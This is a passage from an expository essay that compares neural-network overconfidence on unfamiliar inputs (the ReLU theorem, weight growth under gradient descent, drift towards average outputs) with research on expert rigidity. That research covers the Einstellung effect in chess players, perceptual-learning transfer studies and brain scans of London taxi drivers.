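2. There are finitely many on-off patterns. They divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own formula. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it.
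3. Multiply every number in an input by a growing factor α, and the input travels along a straight ray. The ray can't leave a convex region and re-enter it later, and the regions eventually run out, so beyond some point the ray stays in one region for good.
4. In that last region, each logit is a constant plus a slope times α. The label with the steepest slope takes the lead, and its lead grows without limit.
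5. Softmax depends only on the gaps, so confidence in that label tends to 100%.

In a made-up example with two labels, the gap in the last region might be 0.2α − 1. Confidence is then 73% at α = 10, 95% at α = 20 and 99.9% at α = 40. Only the size of the input has changed, and the network has no new evidence for the label.

The proof covers convolutional and residual networks as well as simple ones. It assumes that no two labels have identical slopes in the region, since identical slopes would be odd in a trained network, and it makes an exception for a negligible set of directions in which two labels tie. The condition that matters in practice is that inputs can grow without limit, which pixel values can't do because brightness has a maximum.

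Hein and colleagues therefore tested how much protection this limit gives. They scaled up the pixel values in images of random noise until the networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. When they forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, over 98% of the images still received more than 95% confidence. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, but the scaling it relies on can still produce images that give a network unwarranted confidence.

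Tables of measurements, such as patient records, often have no upper limit on their values. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) describes an earlier proof that, under certain conditions, enlarging a single variable can be enough to make a network overconfident. A misplaced decimal point in a blood test result could enlarge a variable in this way. The paper also proves that when this overconfidence occurs, at least one value in the layer just before the logits must become extreme. A detector that checked for extreme values caught the altered records much more often than softmax confidence alone did.

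The ReLU theorem doesn't involve training time. It holds for almost any set of weights, including the random ones a network starts with. It can explain why silent failures exist, but it gives no reason to expect more training to make them worse.

### Why more training raises confidence

How networks learn gives a reason to expect growth. In the simplest classifier, with two labels and one layer, the gap between the logits is a weighted sum of the input's features. The weights form a vector with a direction and a size. The direction determines the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the gap is zero and the answer flips. Increasing the size leaves the boundary in place but enlarges every other gap, which raises confidence everywhere off the boundary.

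Training reduces a penalty called the logistic loss, which is log(1 + e^(−gap)) for each example. The gap counts as positive if the answer is right. The loss shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. If some direction classifies every training example correctly, the data are called "separable", and the program can always lower the loss further by enlarging the weights.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when the classes are linearly separable, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, keeps increasing the size of the weights indefinitely, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. The direction of the weights settles on the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples.

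For example, take an input with a normalised margin of 0.2, which is the gap it would produce if the weights had size 1.

| Size of weights | Gap | Confidence | Loss if the answer is right | Loss if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 20 | 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

The answer is the same in both rows, so the larger weights change only the confidence. That looks like progress if the answer is right, but if it is wrong, the network is now 98% confident in an error that a user would have double-checked at 73%. The change is slow because the weights grow logarithmically. On the idealised formula, a network whose weights had size 5 after 100 steps would need 100 million steps to reach size 20.

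The theorem covers one-layer classifiers with two or more labels. For deep networks, Soudry and colleagues proved it only in special cases, such as when the earlier layers have stopped changing. But they saw the same pattern in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10. Between the 50th and 4,000th pass through the data, the last layer's weights doubled in size, and the loss on new photographs more than doubled even as the error rate fell. Engineers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights that counteracts their growth.

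In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) tracked the logits of another deep network as it learned CIFAR-10. The logits grew both for test photographs and for photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten categories. Larger logits raise the network's confidence, even about inputs unlike its training data.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects calibration in classifiers with more weights than training examples. The labels depend partly on chance, as when two patients with the same symptoms have different diseases, so the right confidence for an input might be 70%. But the classifier can fit every training label, including the flukes, which makes the data separable, so its weights grow without limit as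 training continues. Wu and colleagues proved that stopping at the right moment gives confidences that approach the true probabilities as the training set grows, while training indefinitely leaves them badly calibrated. Their stopping rule isn't practical because it requires knowing the true weights.

This is the strongest theoretical support for the idea that too much training causes harm, but it is better evidence of overconfidence than of blind spots, because the proof's test inputs come from the same source as the training data.

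### Why rising confidence need not harm detection

Larger weights can cause many more silent failures without changing how well a network separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. With two labels, confidence rises with the gap between their scores. Multiplying every gap by the same number keeps the inputs in the same order, and AUROC depends only on that order. The table gives four invented inputs.

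| Input | Normalised margin | Confidence with weights of size 5 | Confidence with weights of size 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar A | 0.4 | 88% | 99.97% |
| Familiar B | 0.2 | 73% | 98% |
| Unfamiliar C | 0.3 | 82% | 99.8% |
| Unfamiliar D | 0.1 | 62% | 88% |

The familiar input scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75 in both columns. A user who raised the threshold as the weights grew could therefore separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs equally well in both. But with the threshold fixed at 90%, neither unfamiliar input passes in the first column, while C passes in the second.

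With three or more labels, multiplying all the logits by the same factor can change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence. Suppose the first input has one competing label, with a logit 1 below the top label's, and all other labels have negligible probability. The second has nine competing labels, each with a logit 2 below the top. The first input gets 73% confidence and the second 45%. Multiplying all the logits by four raises these to 98.2% and 99.7%, so the second input now ranks higher. This happens because confidence depends on all the competing labels when the logits are small, but increasingly on just the closest one as they grow, until it depends almost entirely on that label.

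Liang and colleagues divided the logits of trained networks by a constant of up to 1,000 and changed each image slightly to raise the network's confidence. For one network trained on 100 categories, the AUROC for distinguishing familiar images from cropped photographs in another collection rose from 0.83 to 0.97. This improvement reflects both changes, so it doesn't show how much came from rescaling alone.

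Rounding is another exception. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so if the confidence for enough inputs rounds to exactly 1, it can no longer rank them. Pearce and colleagues found that this made no difference in the networks they trained from scratch and very little in others. Dividing the logits by ten before applying softmax prevents this rounding.

Real training also changes the direction of the weights and the features that earlier layers extract, so the two-label result describes only part of what happens. Wei and colleagues modified the loss so that a network could no longer reduce it by enlarging its logits. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, a CIFAR-10 network's average AUROC for detecting them rose from 0.92 to 0.97. Removing the incentive to enlarge the logits evidently helped, but the new loss may also have led the network to learn different features, so the gain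 doesn't prove that logit growth alone had been harming detection.

### Why many networks become more cautious

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that confidence often falls as inputs get stranger, although the ReLU theorem suggests it should rise. They trained networks on eight collections of images and text and tested them on altered or unusual versions, such as sketches of objects that appeared as photographs in the training data. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs moved towards the best answer the network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training data, so ten equally common labels would get 10% each.

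They trace the drift to the later layers. Training tunes these layers to a small set of feature combinations, and familiar inputs produce strong signals in those combinations. Unfamiliar inputs mostly don't, so their signals shrink from layer to layer, leaving the network's built-in constants, which are close to the average answer. Pearce and colleagues describe a similar filtering effect. They fed a digit-recognition network about 100 million random black-and-white patterns, and the patterns it classified with the highest confidence all had digit-like features.

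The drift has clear exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to mislead the network, the signals grew instead of shrinking and the outputs moved away from the average. In a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, the estimates drifted toward the average when the faces were blurred but not when they were speckled. The network gave speckled faces higher ages, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The results are also averages over whole collections, which could hide a minority of confident errors. For one of the eight collections, a set of product reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, which would probably have received less confident answers anyway.

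Hein and colleagues measured confidence on ordinary unfamiliar images, and their results only partly fit the tendency toward higher confidence far from the training data. Their digit network became less confident as the inputs got further from digits, averaging 99% confidence on digits, 82% on handwritten letters, 65% on pictures of clothing and 46% on noise. Their CIFAR-10 network averaged 95% on familiar photographs and 76% on photographs from other categories, but its average rose to 83% on noise.

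Whether a drift towards the average makes a network abstain depends on what it was trained to predict. Kang and colleagues set up a task that gave 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A standard classifier never abstained, because abstaining was not one of its labels. They trained another network to predict the points for each option. With ten labels, a blind guess scores −3.5 points on average, so this network abstained by default, and it did so more often as the inputs got stranger.

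### When each account applies

The ReLU theorem and the drift don't contradict each other, because they concern different inputs. Hein and colleagues let inputs grow without limit, while the theory in Kang and colleagues restricts them to a fixed maximum size. Pearce and colleagues add that the usual diagrams of runaway confidence are misleading because they have only two dimensions. In two dimensions, the obvious way to make a strange input is to magnify a familiar one, whereas a strange photograph shows something else within the same range of brightness. Runaway confidence is therefore the main concern for measurements with no upper limit, and drift is the better guide to deep networks that process images or text.

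Neither account gives much reason to expect low confidence on near inputs. An ordinary-looking X-ray with one wrong shadow contains nearly all the features the network responds to, so there is no reason to expect its signals to shrink. Pearce and colleagues estimated how much different causes contributed to missed detections in image networks trained from scratch. Average AUROC was 0.88. Of the shortfall from a perfect score, 0.04 came from unfamiliar inputs landing in regions of high confidence and from ambiguous familiar ones. Another 0.07 came from overlap, where a familiar and an unfamiliar image produce nearly the same values in the last layer, so no confidence score computed from those values can tell them apart. Networks first trained on a broad range of photographs had almost no overlap, but all the unfamiliar images came from unrelated collections, so near inputs might still overlap.

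In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) try to explain both behaviours with one theory. They argue that, on inputs far from its training data, a network either extends its last straight line or falls back on an average, and does not compute the rule that produced the data in either case. They trained 15 small networks to reproduce x² for inputs between −3 and 3, using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. In 14 of them, the output kept growing as inputs moved past that range in either direction. One of these networks returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000.

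Rocha and colleagues limit runaway behaviour to networks that predict unbounded numbers and have no normalisation, a step that rescales signals to a standard size. They reason that softmax confidences can't diverge. The percentages can't, but the logits behind them can, and a confidence stuck near 100% is the failure at issue. The drift doesn't seem to require normalisation either, since Kang and colleagues observed it in networks with and without it. Their suggestion that falling back on an average may be more dangerous is more persuasive for numerical predictions, because a dose close to the average looks plausible, while people notice an absurdly large one.

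### How this compares with CHREST

A radial basis function (RBF) network stores training examples and scores each label by how close the input is to them. Each example's influence fades quickly with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that the network splits its confidence almost evenly among the labels for any input far enough from every stored example.

| | CHREST | ReLU classifier | RBF network |
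|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Thousands of separate patterns | Weights that all inputs share | Training examples |
| Test for mismatch | Compares pattern and input, but only when learning | None | Distance to each example |
| Output when nothing fits | No chunk, or a poorly matching one | A label, with high or low confidence | Nearly equal confidence in every label |
| Effect of repeating learned material | Almost none | Larger weights and higher confidence | Slightly wider zone of high confidence |

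The proof gives a distance beyond which the RBF network has low confidence in every label. With ten labels and convenient values for the other settings, its confidence in each label is between 9% and 11% once an input is 2.2 units from the nearest example. If further training made the weights four times as large, that distance would grow only to 2.5. So storing patterns doesn't by itself produce blind spots for far inputs. The RBF network stores patterns more literally than CHREST does, yet it gives the most reliable "don't know" signal of the three because its confidence depends directly on distance. It can still have blind spots for near inputs, since these lie close to a stored example by definition.

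Small chunks in CHREST and unusually weak or extreme signals in a ReLU classifier's later layers are signs of an unfamiliar input, but neither model's output includes them. Both models also confuse inputs that training hasn't required them to distinguish. CHREST sorts two patterns to the same node until training forces it to separate them, and a classifier merges images whose differences never affected a training label.

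Long training may bring classifiers closer to a system of stored patterns. According to *BootOOD* (2025), the inputs for each label bunch around a central point late in training, and the network then behaves much like a rule that picks the nearest centre. It has in effect one stored pattern per label, where CHREST has thousands, and the nearest centre can still be any distance from the input. Researchers haven't settled whether this bunching makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that forcing tighter clusters did make them harder to detect. But it cites a 2022 study by Haas and colleagues as evidence that causing the bunching early improves detection, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites the same study as evidence that bunching harms it.

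CHREST and neural networks differ most clearly in how they respond to repetition. Unlike CHREST, a classifier that already labels every training example correctly keeps changing when it is trained on the same examples again, because its weights keep growing. The popular idea that patterns harden with use therefore describes gradient descent better than chunks. But the added training makes the network more confident, while its answers may stay the same or improve.

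## Experiments on human experts given unusual problems

A few minutes of practice can be enough to make people miss an easy answer. In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water with three imaginary jugs. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example in which the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jug, then use it to fill the 21-unit jug once and the 3-unit jug twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units.

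Luchins gave people five water-jug problems that could all be solved by the same method, then two that also had a shortcut. With jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, for instance, the usual method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but 23 − 3 is quicker. Over 80% of people missed the shortcut. Luchins then set a problem that only the shortcut could solve, and 64% failed it, compared with 5% of a group that had skipped the first five problems.

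This is the classic demonstration of the Einstellung effect, but its participants had solved only five puzzles and were not experts. Bilalić and colleagues adapted the design for chess players, whose ratings measure skill precisely.

### A quick checkmate that strong players miss

Their first experiment used a position with two ways to force checkmate. One took five moves and was a smothered mate, a famous sequence in which a player sacrifices the queen so that an enemy piece blocks its own king's escape. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The researchers asked 34 strong players to find the shortest win, with no time limit, and recorded them thinking aloud. Players who missed the three-move mate then saw the position again with one black bishop on a different square, which ruled out the smothered mate but not the shorter solution.

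All six grandmasters found the short mate, as did three of the six international masters and two of the eleven masters. None of the eleven candidate masters (players at the level that chess federations and the recall studies call "expert") found it. Once smothered mate was impossible, everyone who had missed the short mate found it, so they had the knowledge they needed but the familiar solution had kept them from using it.

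Bilalić and colleagues used no warm-up problems, because strong chess players already know smothered mate so well. The players' fixation on this familiar solution came from years of ordinary chess, which makes it better evidence about expertise than Luchins's water-jug experiments. Kilov (2021), who argues in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* that experts adapt poorly to change, describes these players as becoming fixated after four problems with the same solution, but that is true only of an earlier experiment by Saariluoma.

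The researchers also tried the position on several players below candidate master, and all of them missed the short mate too, so expertise hadn't made anyone worse at this problem than less trained players were.

A second experiment used five more typical positions and 36 new players, who had five minutes to find the best move in each. In each position, a familiar move looked good, but a less familiar one was better. All 36 players solved one of the positions. In the other four, grandmasters and international masters found the better move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. Again, everyone who missed a better move found it when the familiar one no longer worked.

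Stronger players more often saw the better move immediately, and they were also more likely to find it after first thinking of something else. Excluding one position in which nobody saw it immediately, the top group did so in 11 of 12 cases, masters in 13 of 24, and candidate masters in 11 of 32. Template theory attributes this to stronger players' finer patterns, which lead them to rare moves as well as common ones.

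### How much skill the trap costs

To measure how large the effect was, the researchers gave 24 weaker players only the versions without the familiar solution. Chess ratings average about 1500, with a standard deviation of 200. Candidate masters are about three standard deviations above average, masters four and international masters five. The weaker players ranged from average (class C) to two standard deviations above it (class A). The table compares each group that saw the familiar solution with a group three standard deviations weaker that did not.

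| Experiment | Players facing the familiar solution | Found the better one | Weaker players without the familiar solution | Found the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | International masters | 50% | Class A | 63% |
| First | Masters | 18% | Class B | 13% |
| First | Candidate masters | 0% | Class C | 0% |
| Second | Grandmasters and international masters | 92% | Class A | 91% |
| Second | Masters | 69% | Class B | 66% |
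| Second | Candidate masters | 35% | Class C | 47% |

The familiar solution therefore lowered experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill, or 600 rating points. By the standard rating formula, a player can expect to score about 3% against an opponent rated 600 points higher. The 600-point estimate is rough, because each weaker group had only eight players. In the first experiment, 63% was five people and 13% was one.

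Bilalić and colleagues conclude that greater expertise brings greater flexibility. Stronger players did find the better move more often. But the table shows a loss of about the same size at every level, so the trap may have been just as strong for international masters as for candidate masters. The international masters had more skill to lose, and what remained was more often enough to solve the problem. Even the grandmasters' perfect score is compatible with this reading. A loss of three standard deviations would put them between class A players, most of whom found the mate when the trap was absent, and candidate masters, all of whom did. And with only six grandmasters, the perfect score may overstate how reliably grandmasters solve the problem. A curve the researchers fitted to all the experts' results gives an average grandmaster a 64% chance of finding the short mate.

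The third experiment tested for the opposite mistake, rejecting a familiar plan because of a familiar warning sign. Twelve specialists in one opening saw three similar positions. In the first, a standard pawn advance was the best move. In the second, a white bishop stood on a different square, which made the advance bad. All twelve solved both. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but White's knight had also moved, and the advance was good again.

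Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the other seven players did. Most had considered the advance and dismissed it. The third position is a good example of a near unfamiliar input, because moving one knight reverses the answer. But every player had just solved the second position, and no comparison group saw the third one on its own, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the warning sign from the difficulty of the position.

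### Did the players notice?

In the first experiment, all the players spotted smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Grandmasters took a median of 7 seconds to find the short mate. The international masters, masters and candidate masters who missed it searched for 9, 8 and 8 seconds respectively before answering smothered mate. In the second experiment, successful and unsuccessful players at each level also searched for similar lengths of time, so the players who failed were evidently no lazier than those who succeeded.

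If an answer announced as final counts as confident, the silent failure rate was 0% for grandmasters, 50% for international masters, 82% for masters and 100% for candidate masters. Silent failures were rarer among more skilled players, though the researchers didn't ask anyone to rate their confidence. The failures were also minor, since the players still found a forced checkmate, but one that took two moves longer than necessary. The error was more serious in one position in the second experiment, where the familiar move led to a forced loss. A quarter of the strongest group and a third of the masters still missed the better move.

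The researchers also asked twelve other experts to look at both solutions to the first problem and predict how many players would find the shorter one.

| Players | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| International masters | 86% | 50% |
| Masters | 74% | 18% |
| Candidate masters | 59% | 0% |

One of the twelve advised the researchers to find a harder problem because "No Master would miss [the shorter solution] in this position." The twelve predicted success rates of 97%, 89% and 73% in the second experiment, but the actual rates were 92%, 69% and 35%. Their average rating was 2231, between the averages of the candidate masters and the masters, so their least accurate predictions were about players of roughly their own strength. However, they had already seen the answers, and a solution looks obvious once someone has pointed it out. They were also judging other people, so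 their predictions show that experts underestimate the trap, but not how sure each of them would have been of a wrong answer.

Eye movements give more direct evidence that the players were unaware of how narrowly they were searching. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes a study that tracked the gaze of two new groups of candidate masters. One group saw the position with both solutions, and nobody found the short mate. These players said they had looked for a shorter solution after spotting smothered mate, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for smothered mate and spent little time on the others. The second group saw the version without smothered mate, and everyone solved it. They looked equally at both sets of squares at first, then concentrated on those that mattered for the short mate just before announcing the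 answer.

Bilalić and colleagues suggest that a player's first idea directs attention towards evidence for it, while the player sincerely believes that the search is open-minded. CHREST's simulated eye has a similar bias, since it looks first where a recognised chunk should continue. The effect also persisted when the familiar solution was no longer available. Players who had already seen the version with the familiar solution took 78 seconds to solve the version without it, while players of similar strength who had not seen the earlier version took 37 seconds.

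The 2010 paper also cites a simpler case of people seeing what they expect, a 1949 experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards in the wrong colour, such as a black three of hearts. Even when people saw a card for a full second, they often reported a normal one. They knew normal cards very well and still failed silently on a near input, but the experiment doesn't show whether card players are more prone to this than people who have handled few cards.

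### A replication with some doubt in it

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, repeated the eye-tracking test with 17 experts and 17 unrated club players, whom they called novices. Each of the four test positions seemed to offer a familiar checkmate in one corner of the board, but the mate didn't work. In the first position, the familiar move was still useful, but a move elsewhere was better. In the other three, the familiar move was a blunder.

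Eight people in each group chose the familiar move in the first position, so the experts were neither more nor less likely to choose it, though a moderate difference in either direction could easily have gone undetected in groups this small. The eight experts who chose it kept looking at the familiar corner throughout, as did the novices who chose it, while the nine experts who found the best move gradually looked away. In the other three positions, no expert blundered, and most novices avoided the blunders too.

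Players evidently find it easier to abandon a familiar idea when they can see that it fails. The forced loss in the earlier experiment suggests that it also matters how easily they can see this. Checking a move gives useful feedback only if the player looks far enough ahead to find the refutation.

The players' later explanations make the failures look less silent. Two of the eight trapped experts and four of the eight novices had not ruled out a checkmate that didn't exist. The rest thought the move would improve their position, and several of the experts were unsure it was best. One called it promising but unclear. The experts expressed these doubts in interviews after the test, when the researchers had already outlined the relevant corner of the board, so some of the uncertainty could be hindsight.

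Sheridan and Reingold also give a reason for caution about the original eye-tracking result. A player may look back at the familiar corner because they are stuck on the first idea, or because they are working out how a better move elsewhere would affect the pieces there. Total looking time doesn't show which. In Sheridan and Reingold's experiment, the successful experts looked at the corner more often than the trapped players did, but for less time on each visit.

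### When the rules change

Writers who think expertise makes people rigid often cite experiments outside chess. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had bridge players compete against a computer under altered rules. Bilalić and colleagues report that deep changes to the game's structure hurt experts more than novices, while changes to its appearance hurt novices more. Kilov says more simply that experts generally suffered more from any change. Either way, the experts still beat the novices at the altered game. Masters in the mirror-image study likewise lost more of their performance than weaker players but still finished ahead.

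Jennifer Wiley's experiment with baseball fans found that knowledge could lower performance. People saw three words and looked for a fourth that goes with all of them. For "plate", "broken" and "shot", the answer is "glass", but "plate" is likely to make a baseball fan think of "home". On misleading items like this, people who knew more about baseball did worse.

The water-level task gave a similar result at first. Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt asked people to judge the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. The surface stays horizontal, but waitresses and bartenders judged it less accurately than people with less experience of serving drinks. Two years later, Ross Vasta and colleagues repeated the experiment with better controls and found that experience with liquids helped.

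Bilalić and colleagues object that all these studies test people outside their expertise. Bridge with new rules is a new game, baseball fans aren't experts at word puzzles, and carrying drinks isn't the same as judging angles. The objection is strong for baseball and the water-level task, where the test has little to do with what the experts learned to do. It is weaker for bridge, because the altered game closely resembled the real one, and the blind-spot claim concerns situations where old patterns almost fit. If every change of rules puts people outside their expertise, no experiment could show that experts adapt badly to change.

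Kilov cites a study of accountants that is harder to dismiss, because applying new tax rules is part of their job. Garry Marchant and colleagues found that expert accountants were worse than novices at using a new tax law that replaced an old rule on deductions. This meets the strict test of the first prediction, since the less trained people did better. But Kilov gives no figures, and the result does not show that the experts failed to notice the change.

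Experts can also contradict themselves on familiar problems. Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner found that experienced bushfire fighters reversed their forecasts of a fire's path when the same problem appeared in a different context. The one senior expert in the study handled that problem correctly. Bilalić and colleagues compare this person to the grandmasters in their own study, but one firefighter is very little evidence about the effect of more experience.

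### Why comparing players can't settle what training does

The chess experiments compare different people at one time, but the third prediction is about how one person changes with more training. Players earn high ratings by finding better moves than their opponents, which depends partly on resisting traps. Perhaps flexible players become grandmasters while rigid ones remain candidate masters. Grandmasters would then be the most flexible group even if years of practice had made each of them a little more rigid.

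Grandmasters have also seen more kinds of position, including more of the rare ones. Their advantage could come from this variety, which would make it weak evidence about the effect of repetition. Bilalić and colleagues designed their third experiment partly to address this problem, by choosing specialists who all knew the same opening. But the stronger specialists probably still knew more related positions.

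The comparison counts against the claim that training makes players much more rigid. If it did, the most trained players should have been the easiest to trap, unless selection was strong enough to reverse the pattern, but they were the hardest. There could still be a smaller harmful effect that these results don't show. It would help to test the same players over several years, or to randomly assign half of a group to practise smothered mates for a month. Luchins in effect ran a very short version of the second experiment, and the practice did harm.

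### Experiments that vary the amount of practice

Research on perceptual learning, the improvement in seeing or hearing with practice, includes longer experiments of this kind. Jeter, Dosher and colleagues (2010), in *Specificity of perceptual learning increases with increased training*, trained 28 people to judge which way a faint striped patch tilted from a fixed angle. The patch appeared in one of two opposite corners of a screen, and on some trials random visual noise partly masked it. They randomly assigned people to 2, 4, 8 or 12 blocks of practice, with seven people in each group. Each person in the 12-block group made 7,488 judgements over six days.

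Everyone then switched to the other two corners and a different reference angle. To see how much of the training carried over, the researchers measured the contrast between light and dark that people needed in order to judge correctly 75% of the time. They fitted it with a learning curve:

contrast needed = k × (blocks practised + blocks carried over)^(−q) + a

Here *a* is the level at which improvement stops, *k* is the room for improvement and *q* is the speed of learning. Someone who carries over two blocks of practice starts the new task at the level a beginner would reach after two blocks.

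| Blocks of training | Blocks carried over, with visual noise | Blocks carried over, without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.81 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 1.44 | 1.97 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 0.84 |

After two blocks of training, people kept nearly everything they had learned. After twelve, they started the noisy version of the new task at a beginner's level, and so did worse on it than people with a sixth as much training. This matches the first and third predictions, and the experiment assigned the amount of practice at random. Long training cancelled the benefit of short training but did not push people below a beginner's level. They could still learn the new task, though slightly more slowly than they had learned the first.

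Carry-over also fell when there was no noise, but the differences among the four groups were well within what chance could produce. Individuals varied a lot, and with so few people in each group, Jeter and colleagues couldn't exclude the possibility that each person transfers either everything or nothing, and that long training changes only how many people do each. Because a tone sounded after every mistake, the experiment couldn't show whether people would have noticed their errors unaided.

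Jeter and colleagues think learners adjust the weight they give to different visual signals. Early practice favours signals that are useful for many such judgements, and later practice narrows the weighting to the exact angle being trained, which hurts performance when the angle changes. This resembles a neural network's response to repetition more than CHREST's.

One reply is that long training of this kind causes some sensory adaptation, a loss of sensitivity from looking repeatedly at the same thing in the same place. *Serial dependence predicts generalization in perceptual learning* reanalyses a 2012 experiment in which Hila Harris and colleagues varied how people practised finding a target in a texture. When the target always appeared in one place, the improvement was limited to that place. It carried over to a new location when the target switched randomly between two places, or when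 trials without a target broke up the sequence. On this view, monotonous training causes much of the failure to generalize that researchers had attributed to learning itself.

The reply probably explains only part of Jeter and colleagues' result. Their patches switched randomly between two corners, although each person saw the same pair of corners and the same reference angle throughout. Adaptation also doesn't always limit transfer. *Generalization in perceptual learning across stimuli and tasks* reports that, for targets away from the centre of vision, training with adaptation carried over to two other visual tasks, but training without it did not.

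Longer training can also widen transfer. In *Generalization Lags behind Learning on an Auditory Perceptual Task* (2010), people practised telling short time intervals apart by ear. They improved on the trained condition within two days but on an untrained one only after four. Training can also leave performance on other tasks unchanged. Kilov describes an experiment in which 12 hours of Tetris made novices better at mentally rotating Tetris-like shapes but had no effect on their general spatial ability.

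Some of these studies measure the gap between performance on familiar and new material, which can grow even while both improve. *The time course of stimulus-specific perceptual learning* (2024) found that the gap in accuracy grew steadily with the logarithm of the number of training trials and was detectable after about 100 trials. Learning therefore became more specific with practice, but performance on new material didn't necessarily fall. Jeter and colleagues' noisy condition is stronger evidence of harm because performance on the new task got worse.

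False recognition may first rise and then fall with training. In *Temporal dynamics of generalization and representational distortion* (2010), students learned to distinguish complex sounds. As they improved, they became more likely to respond to certain sounds they had never heard, but this tendency faded with further training. If those responses were mistaken recognition, they resemble the chess recall errors that were most common among players of middling skill. The risk might then be greatest somewhere in the middle of training, and an experiment that tested people only at the beginning and the end would miss it.

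## London taxi drivers: brain scans and tests of new learning

The longest training in Jeter and colleagues' experiment lasted six days. London's taxi drivers usually train for three or four years before they get a licence, then use what they learned every working day, often for decades. They are also the experts described in the popular claim about rigid chunks. Researchers at University College London have scanned their brains, taught them new streets and tested their memory for objects on a table.

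### The Knowledge

London's black-cab drivers must pass a set of examinations on the city's layout, known as the Knowledge. The requirement dates from 1865, according to Language Log's *The Knowledge* (2024). Candidates learn about 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest within six miles of Charing Cross station. *Plasticity in the Human Hippocampus*, a doctoral thesis by Woollett (2010), describes how trainees did this at the time. They started with 320 routes from an official guide and travelled them repeatedly, usually on small motorbikes. They also recited the routes aloud, often to a fellow trainee who could point out mistakes. By the end they knew more than 600 routes in the city, plus many into the suburbs.

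Trainees took written tests, then a series of oral examinations called appearances. An examiner named two places anywhere in London, and the candidate had to give the shortest route between them. A perfect performance earned 12 points, which was enough to complete a stage, while four zeros in a row sent the candidate back to the previous stage. Trainees sat between 12 and 20 appearances on average, and up to 60% never qualified.

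The Knowledge therefore combines repetition with variety. Trainees repeat set routes, but they can't pass by reciting them, because the examiner can ask for a journey they have never practised. This is closer to perceptual-learning training in which the target's location changes than to training in which it stays fixed.

### What the scans found

According to Memory Key's *Latest London taxi driver study shows brain changes driven by learning* (2012), Maguire and colleagues' first scans, in 2000, included 16 taxi drivers, all right-handed men who had done the job for 1.5 to 42 years (14.3 on average). The back (posterior) part of the hippocampus was larger in the drivers than in the comparison group, and the front (anterior) part was smaller. Drivers with more years in the job had a larger posterior part on the right side and a smaller anterior part.

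That comparison left open whether years of driving or the stress of the job might affect the brain, regardless of what a driver knows about London. *London taxi drivers and bus drivers* (Maguire, Woollett and Spiers, 2006) therefore compared taxi drivers with bus drivers who had similar driving experience and stress but followed fixed routes. The taxi drivers again had more grey matter towards the back of the hippocampus and less at the front. Volume was related to years of experience only in the taxi drivers, so knowledge of the city is a better explanation than driving itself.

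*Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes* (Woollett and Maguire, 2011) tested whether people with a large posterior hippocampus are more likely to become taxi drivers. The study followed 79 male trainees and 31 other men for about three years. At the start, the trainees who would later qualify did not differ from the others in memory, IQ or hippocampal volume. By the second scan, 39 of the returning trainees had qualified and 20 had not. The posterior hippocampus had grown on both sides in the men who qualified. The study found no change in the trainees who failed or in the comparison group, and no shrinkage at the front of the hippocampus in any group.

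This is much better evidence that learning London changes the brain, because it compares each man with his earlier self. It doesn't prove that everyone's hippocampus would respond the same way. The men who qualified had studied for 35 hours a week, compared with 17 for those who failed, and Woollett and Maguire acknowledge that the men who qualified may also have been genetically predisposed to this kind of change. The growth was also subtle. Woollett reports in her thesis that the groups' hippocampal volumes still didn't differ at the second scan.

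The lack of shrinkage in the anterior hippocampus is harder to interpret. Woollett and Maguire suggest that the posterior hippocampus grows first and the anterior shrinks later, which would fit the earlier correlations with years of driving. They would need to scan the same men again to confirm this.

### Why volume is not evidence about chunks

A scan measures how much grey matter a region contains, but not what a person knows or how flexibly they can use that knowledge. Woollett and Maguire could not tell whether the growth came from new neurons, more connections between neurons, or supporting cells called glia. CHREST's rules make no predictions about the volume of brain tissue, so the scans cannot test them.

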